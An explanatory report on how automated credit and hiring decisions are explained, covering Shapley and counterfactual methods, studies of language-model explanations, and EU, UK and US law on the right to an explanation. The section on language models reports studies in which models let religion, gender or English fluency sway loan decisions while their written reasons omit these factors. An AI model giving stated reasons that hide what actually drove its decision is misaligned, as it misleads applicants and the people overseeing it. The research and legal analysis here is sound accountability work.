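*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) pointed out that Shapley values for a model are not unique, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) described the choice of baseline, or comparison, as "somewhat arbitrary". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly argues that the method is not at fault, because different baselines answer different questions. It is a mistake to leave the baseline out, however, because a Shapley value reported without specifying how the missing inputs were filled in is "an underdetermined quantity".

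A letter can include the comparison without becoming hard to read. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a refusal letter that a language model wrote from SHAP values, using an old German credit data set. It tells the applicant that the requested 48 months is much longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The letter's second reason is the balance of the applicant's current account, but it gives no comparison, so the applicant can't tell what balance would have been better. The paper rates the letter as fully faithful to the credit model. Organisations can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

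### Running the same method twice

Even with the same comparison group, the explanation can vary because software rarely calculates the Shapley formula exactly. The number of combinations doubles with each input, reaching 65,536 with 16 inputs. The usual programs work with samples instead, and different samples can give different answers.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same person to see how much the explanations differed. Their first example is Alice, an applicant whom a credit model refuses with high confidence. In one run, the top three reasons are the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they are her savings, her current account and her credit history.

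Alice's case is unusual. On the data set it comes from, with the same type of model, the leading reason stayed first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. But on a larger data set of 45,000 borrowers, two runs gave different leading reasons in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small fluctuations reorder the reasons when several inputs contribute about equally. An applicant with contributions of −15, −6 and −5 would probably keep her main reason from run to run, while the other two might swap places.

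One way of summarising the background data made the runs agree much better. But on the larger data set, the top three reasons it produced differed from those calculated with the full background data by more than the study's threshold in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A bank could therefore get the same explanation every time, even though that explanation depends on how the data was summarised. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread. On the larger data set, explaining 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a bank could easily repeat the calculation for the people it refuses.

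Different methods disagree as well. LIME, the other main method in studies of credit scoring, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the applicant's. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to a credit-risk model. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order. The input LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home outright, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. On the German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found only six of the top ten in common. The 2026 rankings are averages over 100 people, so they don't show how often switching methods would change the main reason in an individual letter.

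### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation avoids the comparison group altogether. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the idea popular in a 2017 paper, and it is easy to grasp: "you would have got the loan if your income had been 8 thousand higher." For the woman with 42 points, three single changes would each have been enough:

- One fewer missed payment, for a score of 52.
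- Another 8 thousand in income, for a score of 50.
- Another four years at her address, also for a score of 50.

These changes are the same whichever average applicant the bank uses. Combinations also work, such as 4 thousand more in income and two more years. But somebody still has to decide which change is the smallest, because the formula doesn't define how many thousands of income equal one missed payment. The explanation she gets therefore depends on how the software measures the size of a change.

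A counterfactual explanation can suggest a change that is small by common measures of closeness but useless as advice. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of telling someone with a high school diploma to get a master's degree. It tested those measures against the preferences of 20 crowd workers, then gave 41 people realistic credit scenarios over two days. The resulting model has two stages and treats acceptability separately from the size of the change.

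Changing one fact about a person can also change others. Suppose the woman takes the advice about income and moves to another city for a job that pays 8 thousand more. Her time at her address falls to zero, and she scores 48. The advice described the model correctly, but it assumed that everything else in her life would stay the same. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses proposals to recommend actions instead, using a model of how one fact about a person influences another.

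Huang and Grote's main concern is the difference between *recourse*, which helps someone get a better decision next time, and *contestability*, which helps them challenge the decision they already have. Recourse needs facts that the person can change, whereas a claim of discrimination usually depends on facts they can't, such as race or age. Suppose an employer's software would have accepted a candidate called Kenji if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Advice on improving his application would mention only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even if the software scores it as a bigger change.

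A person would first have to find out that the model discriminated against them. Testing one protected characteristic at a time isn't enough, because a model could reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, but not if only their race or only their sex had been different. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

### When a true reason is bad advice

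The problem gets worse when there are several separate grounds for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on US public housing. Under the federal rules, a family can't get a place if its net assets exceed $100,000 or if it owns a home it could live in. The family in the example is ineligible on both grounds. Given the rules and the application, a language model explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family acts on this explanation by reducing its assets and reapplying, it will be refused again because of the home.

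Arunkumar tested 20 language models on 420 refusals under seven sets of rules, three of which covered US benefits and student aid. The rules were written out in full, so opaque decision-making could not account for poor explanations. Some refusals had more than one ground. Among explanations of these refusals that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37 per cent mentioned only facts that the person could change in any way and still be refused.

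The strongest commercial models gave explanations that the person could in principle act on in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, while the weakest model did so in 23 per cent. Asking for every rule that applied helped all the open models that had room to improve. But a bank or agency might well use a small, cheap model to write its letters.

Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was nearly useless for finding these failures. A strong language model found them when Arunkumar had it judge whether acting on the explanation would work. An assessor could apply the same test to a sample of refusal letters, at least where the rules are known exactly.

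Sometimes no advice would help an applicant overturn a refusal. Under the public housing rules, 86 per cent of refusals with several grounds would stand even if the family changed everything it could reasonably be expected to change. That figure counts possible combinations of circumstances, not real families, so the share among real families could be quite different. Still, a letter to such a family should say that no change it could reasonably make would reverse the decision, and perhaps where else to look for housing.

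Assessors also have to choose what "accurate" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares tests of *faithfulness*, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. One test keeps only the stated reasons and checks whether they are enough to produce the result. Another removes them and checks whether the result weakens. The housing letter would pass the first test, because excess assets alone bar the family, but fail the second, because the home would still bar it.

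A third test changes the inputs and compares the model's response with the response the explanation predicts. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that anyone who picks a test must justify it by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice US lenders must send to people they refuse, listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal. They examine a bank's proposal for selecting those reasons with a type of Shapley value, and find that the purpose of the notice supports some of the proposal's choices and leaves others open.

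Current practice falls short if explanations are meant to help people get credit in future. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that standard methods for listing important inputs can point applicants to facts they can't change, or to facts they could change without altering the result.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

In Arunkumar's study, the language models described decisions that fixed rules had already made. If a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no rule to check its account against. Such models often write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. The model also generates this text, which may leave out things that affected the decision even though it looks like a record of how the model decided.

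*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews the evidence on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In tests that began in 2023, researchers planted a hint in a question, and models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. Later findings are more mixed. The written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to work out the answer, but models can go on writing long after they have settled on one. A model may well not need written steps to decide a simple loan application.

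The most relevant experiment for a loan applicant is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested seven language models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model first suggested attributes that might influence the decisions, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. The researchers counted how often the decision flipped in each direction and checked whether the stated reasons cited the attribute. They called an attribute a hidden influence if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

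Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt, relative to income, as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. It did not mention religion in either response. Across all the loan applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

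Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task, by about 1.5 to 2.8 points, without mentioning gender in their explanations. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone. So someone who writes English as a second language could be refused because of her English and get a letter that mentions only her debts. These effects are small, and for most applicants the attribute made no difference, but she can't tell from the letter whether her English affected the decision.

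Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method by giving a model secret instructions to favour certain attributes. The method detected 85 per cent of these hidden biases and never reported a bias that the model openly stated. However, the loan applications were artificial, and the altered versions may have differed in more than the intended attribute, which could even reverse the apparent direction of a bias. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

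*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models. It similarly found that bias in the written reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in the answers, with correlations below 0.6 in most cases. An assessor who read the reasoning and found nothing objectionable would therefore have learned only a little about the decisions.

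It is less clear whether models trained to reason at length explain their decisions more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research that found them substantially more faithful than other models but used only one type of hint, on exam questions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary counterpart on the loan task and found the same number of hidden influences in both. That comparison is closer to the applicant's situation, although it covers only one pair of models.

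A bank can at least test the reasons it passes on to applicants. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the decision changes as that reasoning implies. If the stated reason is two missed payments, the bank can resubmit the application with none. A second refusal would suggest that the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. An approval would show that the missed payments mattered, but other factors, such as the applicant's English, might have mattered too.

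### What people do with explanations

Clerks often see a model's explanation before applicants do. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in missing inputs. In 3,735 reviews, no version reliably made the reviewers more accurate. Several made them more confident, and three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% compared with no explanation.

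This is bad for the applicant, because a clerk who feels more confident in a decision without being right more often is probably less likely to overrule a wrong score. Standard technical measures of a good explanation, such as whether it concentrates on a few inputs, also did not predict which explanations the reviewers would find clear.

Results for lay people are mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to four groups, which received no explanation, importance scores for each input, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range of values. Only the range significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. In the loan example, this is roughly the difference between "an income of 38 thousand" and "any income from 38 thousand up". The applicant learns more about how the model works from the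 second, which takes no extra effort to provide.

People also read things into explanations that aren't there. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took an input's contribution as advice on which way to change it. A contribution of −15 for income only means the woman's income lowered her score relative to the comparison group. In this formula more income does help, but in a more complicated model it might not. Participants also assumed that a pattern they saw for one applicant would hold for others. The study's numbers are small, but the mistake about contributions is easy to make, and a refusal letter could warn against it.

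*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important inputs, especially after a bad result. However, a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person's needs may be worse than a list. None of these experiments followed real applicants through an appeal, so it remains unknown whether better explanations get more wrong decisions corrected.

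### From understanding a refusal to overturning it

To contest a decision, a person has to know how the model works and why it reached that result, according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under EU data protection law. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations still give her weak grounds for contesting it. Suppose a model rejects her loan application, and LIME, a common explanation method, shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. This looks absurd and suggests that the model makes errors on some similar applications. But most models make some errors, and the decision on her application could still be correct.

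Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. The simplest is an error in the data, such as missed payments that belong to somebody else. Another is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as a student's earlier drafts of an essay in a cheating case.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for the same person. Suppose the bank trained 100 such models and 30 of them would approve the woman. If she is creditworthy by the bank's standard, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she isn't, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that the data about her are correct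 and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

She would need the bank's help to get much of this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to show people the data it used, tell them how much equally good models disagree about them, and let them try other values in the model. Huang and Grote also suggest letting people try other values a limited number of times. In the loan example, one try would show her that she scores 62 without the missed payments. This seems more useful than a better-worded list of reasons, because she can look for the error she suspects instead of relying on the bank to pick the right explanation.

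### Was it a good rule in the first place?

All of these methods take the model as given. They can show the woman that having spent one year at her address lowered her score by 6 points compared with an average applicant's, but not whether time at an address should count. It might predict repayment quite well, or it might mostly penalise renters and people who have recently arrived in the country. The US health software that used costs as a stand-in for medical need had a similar fault. An accurate explanation of a patient's low score would still have relied on costs as a measure of her need.

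Huang and Grote treat this as a question of justification, which concerns the model's use on everyone rather than the details of one decision. Justifying that use requires evidence that the model is reliable and fair across the whole population, and they place the burden of providing it on developers and the organisations that make the decisions. An ordinary applicant can't be expected to evaluate the statistics herself. Advice on how to do better next time doesn't address whether the refusal was justified, since it assumes that the refusal was correct and that she is the one who should change.

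For the loan formula, somebody would have to check whether people with 42 points default more often than people with 50, and whether that holds for renters as well as homeowners. This requires repayment records that the bank has and the applicant doesn't.

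## What does the law entitle an affected person to be told?

The bank's information about its refusal is of little use to the applicant unless someone can make the bank share it. In the European Union, the main tool for this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the decision means for them.

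The regulation doesn't define "meaningful". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, did much to clarify the term in its ruling of 27 February 2025 on a dispute that began with a phone contract.

### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer known in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode.

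According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK then complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't explain how it had arrived at her score. The information it gave her also showed very good credit, even though the operator had turned her down as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

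The 2019 decision was final, but the agency sent CK nothing further. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to act. The city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She went to court again, and the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, concluded that an enforcement office had no right to reconsider a final decision. But an enforcement order has to specify exactly what the agency must do, and a duty to give "meaningful information" is not that specific.

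The Vienna court therefore appointed a professor as its expert. He concluded that the agency had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

For the loan software, the applicant would learn from the last item whether an income of 31 thousand gets the same points as one of 30 thousand. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether its explanation was true.

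The Vienna court sent the CJEU six questions. It asked how much a company has to disclose, and whether the disclosure must be enough for the person to contest the decision and verify the explanation. It also asked what should happen if disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision worked and of its result. The court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use Article 22, which allows them to give their view on an automated decision and contest it, and that they can hardly do so without understanding the reasons for the decision.

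The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The company can't avoid this duty by saying its calculations are complex.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because an ordinary person would not find either concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. Under this standard, the bank might tell the loan applicant that it used her income, missed payments and time at her address, that she scored 42 when she needed 50, and that she would have scored 62 without the two missed payments.

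But the ruling gave CK less than the expert had proposed. He wanted her to have the formula so that she could check the agency's explanation. The CJEU did not require companies to disclose enough for that. It only pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets people check whether the data about them are correct.

The words "actually applied" give some protection, because an explanation that doesn't match the real calculation breaks the law. If the agency had sent the operator a different profile from the one CK saw, she was entitled to that profile and to an explanation of the difference. But most people who receive a plausible letter have no reason to suspect a mismatch. The tests of feature attribution and language models showed that a plausible explanation can leave out what mattered. An applicant would have to trust the letter, although a court can appoint an expert to compare it with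 the model.

### Trade secrets, and what CK received

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and can order full or partial disclosure. Protecting a trade secret can't justify telling the person nothing.

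This is a clear improvement for affected people because the company no longer judges its own claim. But someone else may settle the matter using documents the applicant never sees.

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so CK's case went back to Vienna. No published decision appears to show what explanation she finally received, if any. The order to explain had already been final for more than five years when the CJEU ruled. The case was also only about information, so winning it would not have given her the phone contract.

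Another complainant, apparently in dispute with the same agency, did get a final ruling. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that this person complained in December 2018, after the agency sent a three-page answer. The agency denied making automated decisions and claimed that it had no specific scores for the complainant. The court case revealed that it had sent other companies scores in 2016 and 2018 indicating "very good creditworthiness".

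The agency also invoked trade secrets but did not submit the supposedly secret material to the court, despite repeated requests. In May 2025, almost six and a half years after the complaint, the Federal Administrative Court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

### When a decision counts as automated

The right to an explanation of the logic depends on Article 22. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), that article applies only when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. An applicant whose case doesn't meet all three conditions can still ask for a copy of her data, but the bank doesn't have to explain how its software used it.

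Credit agencies could once answer such requests by saying that they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU largely rejected this argument. It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which someone else "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

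According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court saw a risk that people would lack legal protection if only the bank's final step counted as the decision. The applicant could then have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency, which did know, would not have had to explain it to her.

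According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

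The clerk in the loan example followed the score. If the bank's clerks almost always do, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that their signatures don't take the decision outside Article 22. But if the clerks also read bank statements, telephone employers and regularly depart from the score, the decision would probably not count as solely automated, even if the score weighed heavily against this applicant. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. The applicant also can't easily find out how often the clerks overrule the software, because the bank holds those records.

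Recent rulings have made this a serious obstacle. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court considered it enough that the score was decisive for how such companies treated their customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that any actual decision about this man rested on the score. In Germany, the OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) similarly rejected a claim to stop automated scoring from a plaintiff who had not shown that a decision had substantially depended on it.

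These courts have a point, since the GDPR ties the right to a decision rather than to the existence of a score. But the result is awkward for applicants, who have to show that a score determined their refusal before they are entitled to learn how the score worked. The company that turned them down holds much of the evidence.

### A refusal within a minute

The timing of a decision can show that no person made it. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided one such case after the CJEU's ruling. A man had applied for an electricity and gas contract through an agent. Within a minute, the supplier sent an email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The authority concluded that nobody could have checked the documents, queried the database, made the decision and written the message in that time.

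The supplier argued that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people assess them all. The credit agency, KSV1870, argued that it had only made a recommendation and that its calculation method was a trade secret. The authority found that both companies had failed to give him the information he was entitled to. It also found that the agency had breached Article 22, but dismissed the same complaint against the supplier.

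It gave both companies four weeks to explain which of his data went into the score, which mathematical and statistical principles applied, and how each item influenced the result. They also had to describe what the score could mean for his contracts, in terms an average person would understand. These requirements are more detailed than the CJEU's ruling, and an assessor could easily turn them into a checklist.

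The man's objections had already led the supplier to offer him a contract on different terms in January 2024. By then, nearly three months after the refusal, he had signed a more expensive one with a competitor. In February he threatened to sue over wrong or incomplete data, and the agency had someone review his score, which improved.

### The same refusal under other laws

Several laws, including the GDPR, could apply when a lender refuses a loan. They differ mainly in what triggers the applicant's right to information and in what the applicant can do afterwards.

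| Law | Trigger | What she can learn | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic, and the significance and consequences for her | Ask for human intervention, contest the decision, complain to the authority or sue |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, which she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Complain to a regulator; the article itself gives no right to a new decision |
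| UK GDPR, as changed by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and, on request, its logic | Make representations, obtain human intervention, contest the decision, complain or sue |
| US credit law | A refusal or other adverse action on credit, whoever or whatever decided | The specific principal reasons | Dispute errors in her credit report, or sue a lender that fails to give reasons |

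Article 86 of the AI Act would give some affected people a right to an explanation even when a clerk signs off the final decision, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output. The high-risk systems it covers include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The deployer, in this case the bank, must give the explanation, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The explanation must cover the "main elements" of the decision, but these could be less than the procedure actually applied, and no CJEU ruling has yet settled what they include.

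The timetable is also uncertain. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a regulation amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services.

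It is less clear whether Article 86 itself was postponed. It is in the remedies section of the Act's chapter on market surveillance, not among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so someone could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. An applicant would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

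For an ordinary consumer loan, a less well-known EU law, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, may help more. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If the credit assessment involves automated processing, even in part, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of it, give her view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her must tell her that it used automated processing and that she has these rights. She depends on her country having put the directive into national law, and the directive wouldn't have helped CK, who wanted a phone contract.

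The UK relaxed the basic prohibition in February 2026. Its version of the GDPR now generally allows significant automated decisions, with safeguards, but keeps stricter limits for those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and a clerk's signature alone should not count as involvement. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but are not bound by them, because the rulings came after Brexit.

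In the US, the refusal itself triggers the right under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to identify the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

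This would suit the woman whose file contains somebody else's missed payments. She would not have to prove that the decision was automated, and the agency would have to investigate the error, but the lender isn't obliged to reopen her application once the agency has corrected the file. The notice also depends on how the lender selects the "principal" reasons, and the Shapley calculations showed that there may be no single right way to select them.

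### Possible changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider package of amendments, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut compliance costs for businesses. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help firms in the position of the Austrian energy supplier. Companies could also refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection.

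None of this was law by late 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations over the final text were still to come. Until they conclude, Articles 15 and 22 apply unchanged.

The limit on access requests could matter more than it seems, because people often want their data for a dispute about something else, such as a job or a loan. *Digitaler Omnibus*, an overview by the German news site Netzpolitik, mentions that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also summarises a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

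### The Eightfold lawsuit

In the US, two job applicants are trying to establish that the FCRA entitles them to see what hiring software reports about them. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed suit in a California state court against Eightfold AI, which sells such software to large employers. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the allegation that some of this information comes from social media profiles, and lists Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers.

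The case is about information, not about whether the scores discriminate. Holland & Hart's *California’s AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* explains that this distinguishes it from lawsuits such as the one against Workday, another supplier of hiring software. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports", like those of a credit agency. If so, applicants should have received a disclosure, given their authorisation, and been able to see the reports and dispute errors. According to *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026), Kistler complained that she got no feedback and so couldn't address the problem.

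Eightfold denies that the law applies to it. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. It argued that it is a software company, not a consumer reporting agency, and that employers use its product internally to analyse information that applicants themselves provide. The plaintiffs say the software also draws on data from outside the application. By then the case had moved to a federal court in California, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported, so it is still unclear whether applicants have a right to see their scores.

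In this dispute, as in the one over SCHUFA, a company calculates a score, another organisation acts on it, and the company says it therefore owes the applicant nothing. The CJEU looked at how strongly the bank relied on the score. The American court may instead have to decide what kind of business Eightfold is. A developer has some control over that, because it can design its product so that the employer supplies the data and keeps the results.

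### Do individual rights help the people who need them?

One objection to these rights is that they put the work on the person with the least time, money and knowledge. CK had to suspect that the score was the problem, find out which company had produced it, and pursue her complaint through an authority, an enforcement office and several courts. The contract was worth 120 euros a year, so most people would sensibly give up, and someone who has just been refused credit is especially unlikely to pay a lawyer. In the energy case, the campaign group noyb represented the customer.

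The authorities that are supposed to help have limited capacity. In the case that lasted almost six and a half years, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) missed its six-month deadline, so the complaint went to court. The authority has since called for a change to its procedural rules to help it cope with a growing number of cases. Having to examine trade secrets case by case will presumably make this harder.

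A counterargument is that one stubborn complainant can change what a whole industry has to do. Twelve days after the CJEU ruled on CK's case, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the body that represents Austrian credit agencies about the judgment. An agency can't predict who will ask for an explanation, so it has to keep the data and understand its own model well enough to explain any score. Individual complaints also uncovered things that a review of written policies could easily have missed, such as the scores that an agency had denied having and the rating that improved once a person looked at it.

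This second argument is sound in principle, but it depends on companies expecting consequences. An agency has little reason to build explanations into its systems in advance if it can ignore a final order for years and then be given another four-week deadline. A company that does respond may still not say enough. In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025), the data protection authority maintained that a company's answer was inadequate even after the company had supplemented it.

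These rights are worth having, but they would do more for people like CK if the company had to act without being asked. American lenders already have to notify every applicant they refuse, although the reasons they give can lack detail. A better rule would require every refusal to come with an explanation that meets the CJEU's standard and a way to have the decision reviewed, whether or not an employee signed off on the refusal. The Consumer Credit Directive comes fairly close to this for loans. In the meantime, assurance schemes could help by having assessors send access requests as ordinary customers, then record how long the answers take and whether they match how the model works.

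## Do public registers of government algorithms inform the people affected?

Public registers have government bodies describe their software before anyone asks, whereas the Austrian phone customer had to keep asking for an explanation for years. The UK, Australia and the Netherlands have some version of this. These schemes cover only public bodies, so the woman whose bank refused her a loan would find nothing in them about the bank's software. They matter more to people who deal with the state, such as benefit claimants.

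### What the UK standard requires

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing a piece of software, and the government publishes the completed records on a public website. Each record has two tiers. According to the guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), tier 1 is mainly for the general public. It gives the tool's name, a contact address and a few sentences on how the tool works and why the public body uses it. Tier 2 is mainly for journalists, civil society organisations and other public bodies. It identifies the team and the senior official responsible, and describes the tool's role in the decision, human review, appeals, data, technical design and risks. The guidance estimates that a record takes three to five hours to write once the information has been gathered.

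The UK government made algorithmic transparency records mandatory for central government in February 2024. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to departments, and to agencies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Councils and police forces can publish records but don't have to. The government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists a few that have, including Bristol, Camden and West Midlands Police.

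A tool that is in use or on trial needs a record in the register if it deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. This can include software that only scores or sorts cases before an official decides. The requirement is broader than the individual right to an explanation under data protection law, so the register can reveal tools that the people affected have no right to have explained.

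The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. A department is supposed to treat its full internal record as if someone had requested it under the Act. It publishes whatever it would release, and omits or describes more vaguely any details it would black out. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. According to the policy, such cases should be rare, and departments should not apply the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly. Readers may see the word "EXEMPT" in a published record, but they have no way of knowing when a whole record has been withheld.

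The policy specifies no penalty for a body that publishes nothing. Another UK government page, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, lets bodies meet the commitment by showing how they plan to publish a record. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, was among the first departments required to comply. In March 2025, more than a year after the government announced the requirement, an MP asked when DWP would publish records for its algorithms. The minister replied on 1 April that the department was still working to finalise them (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025).

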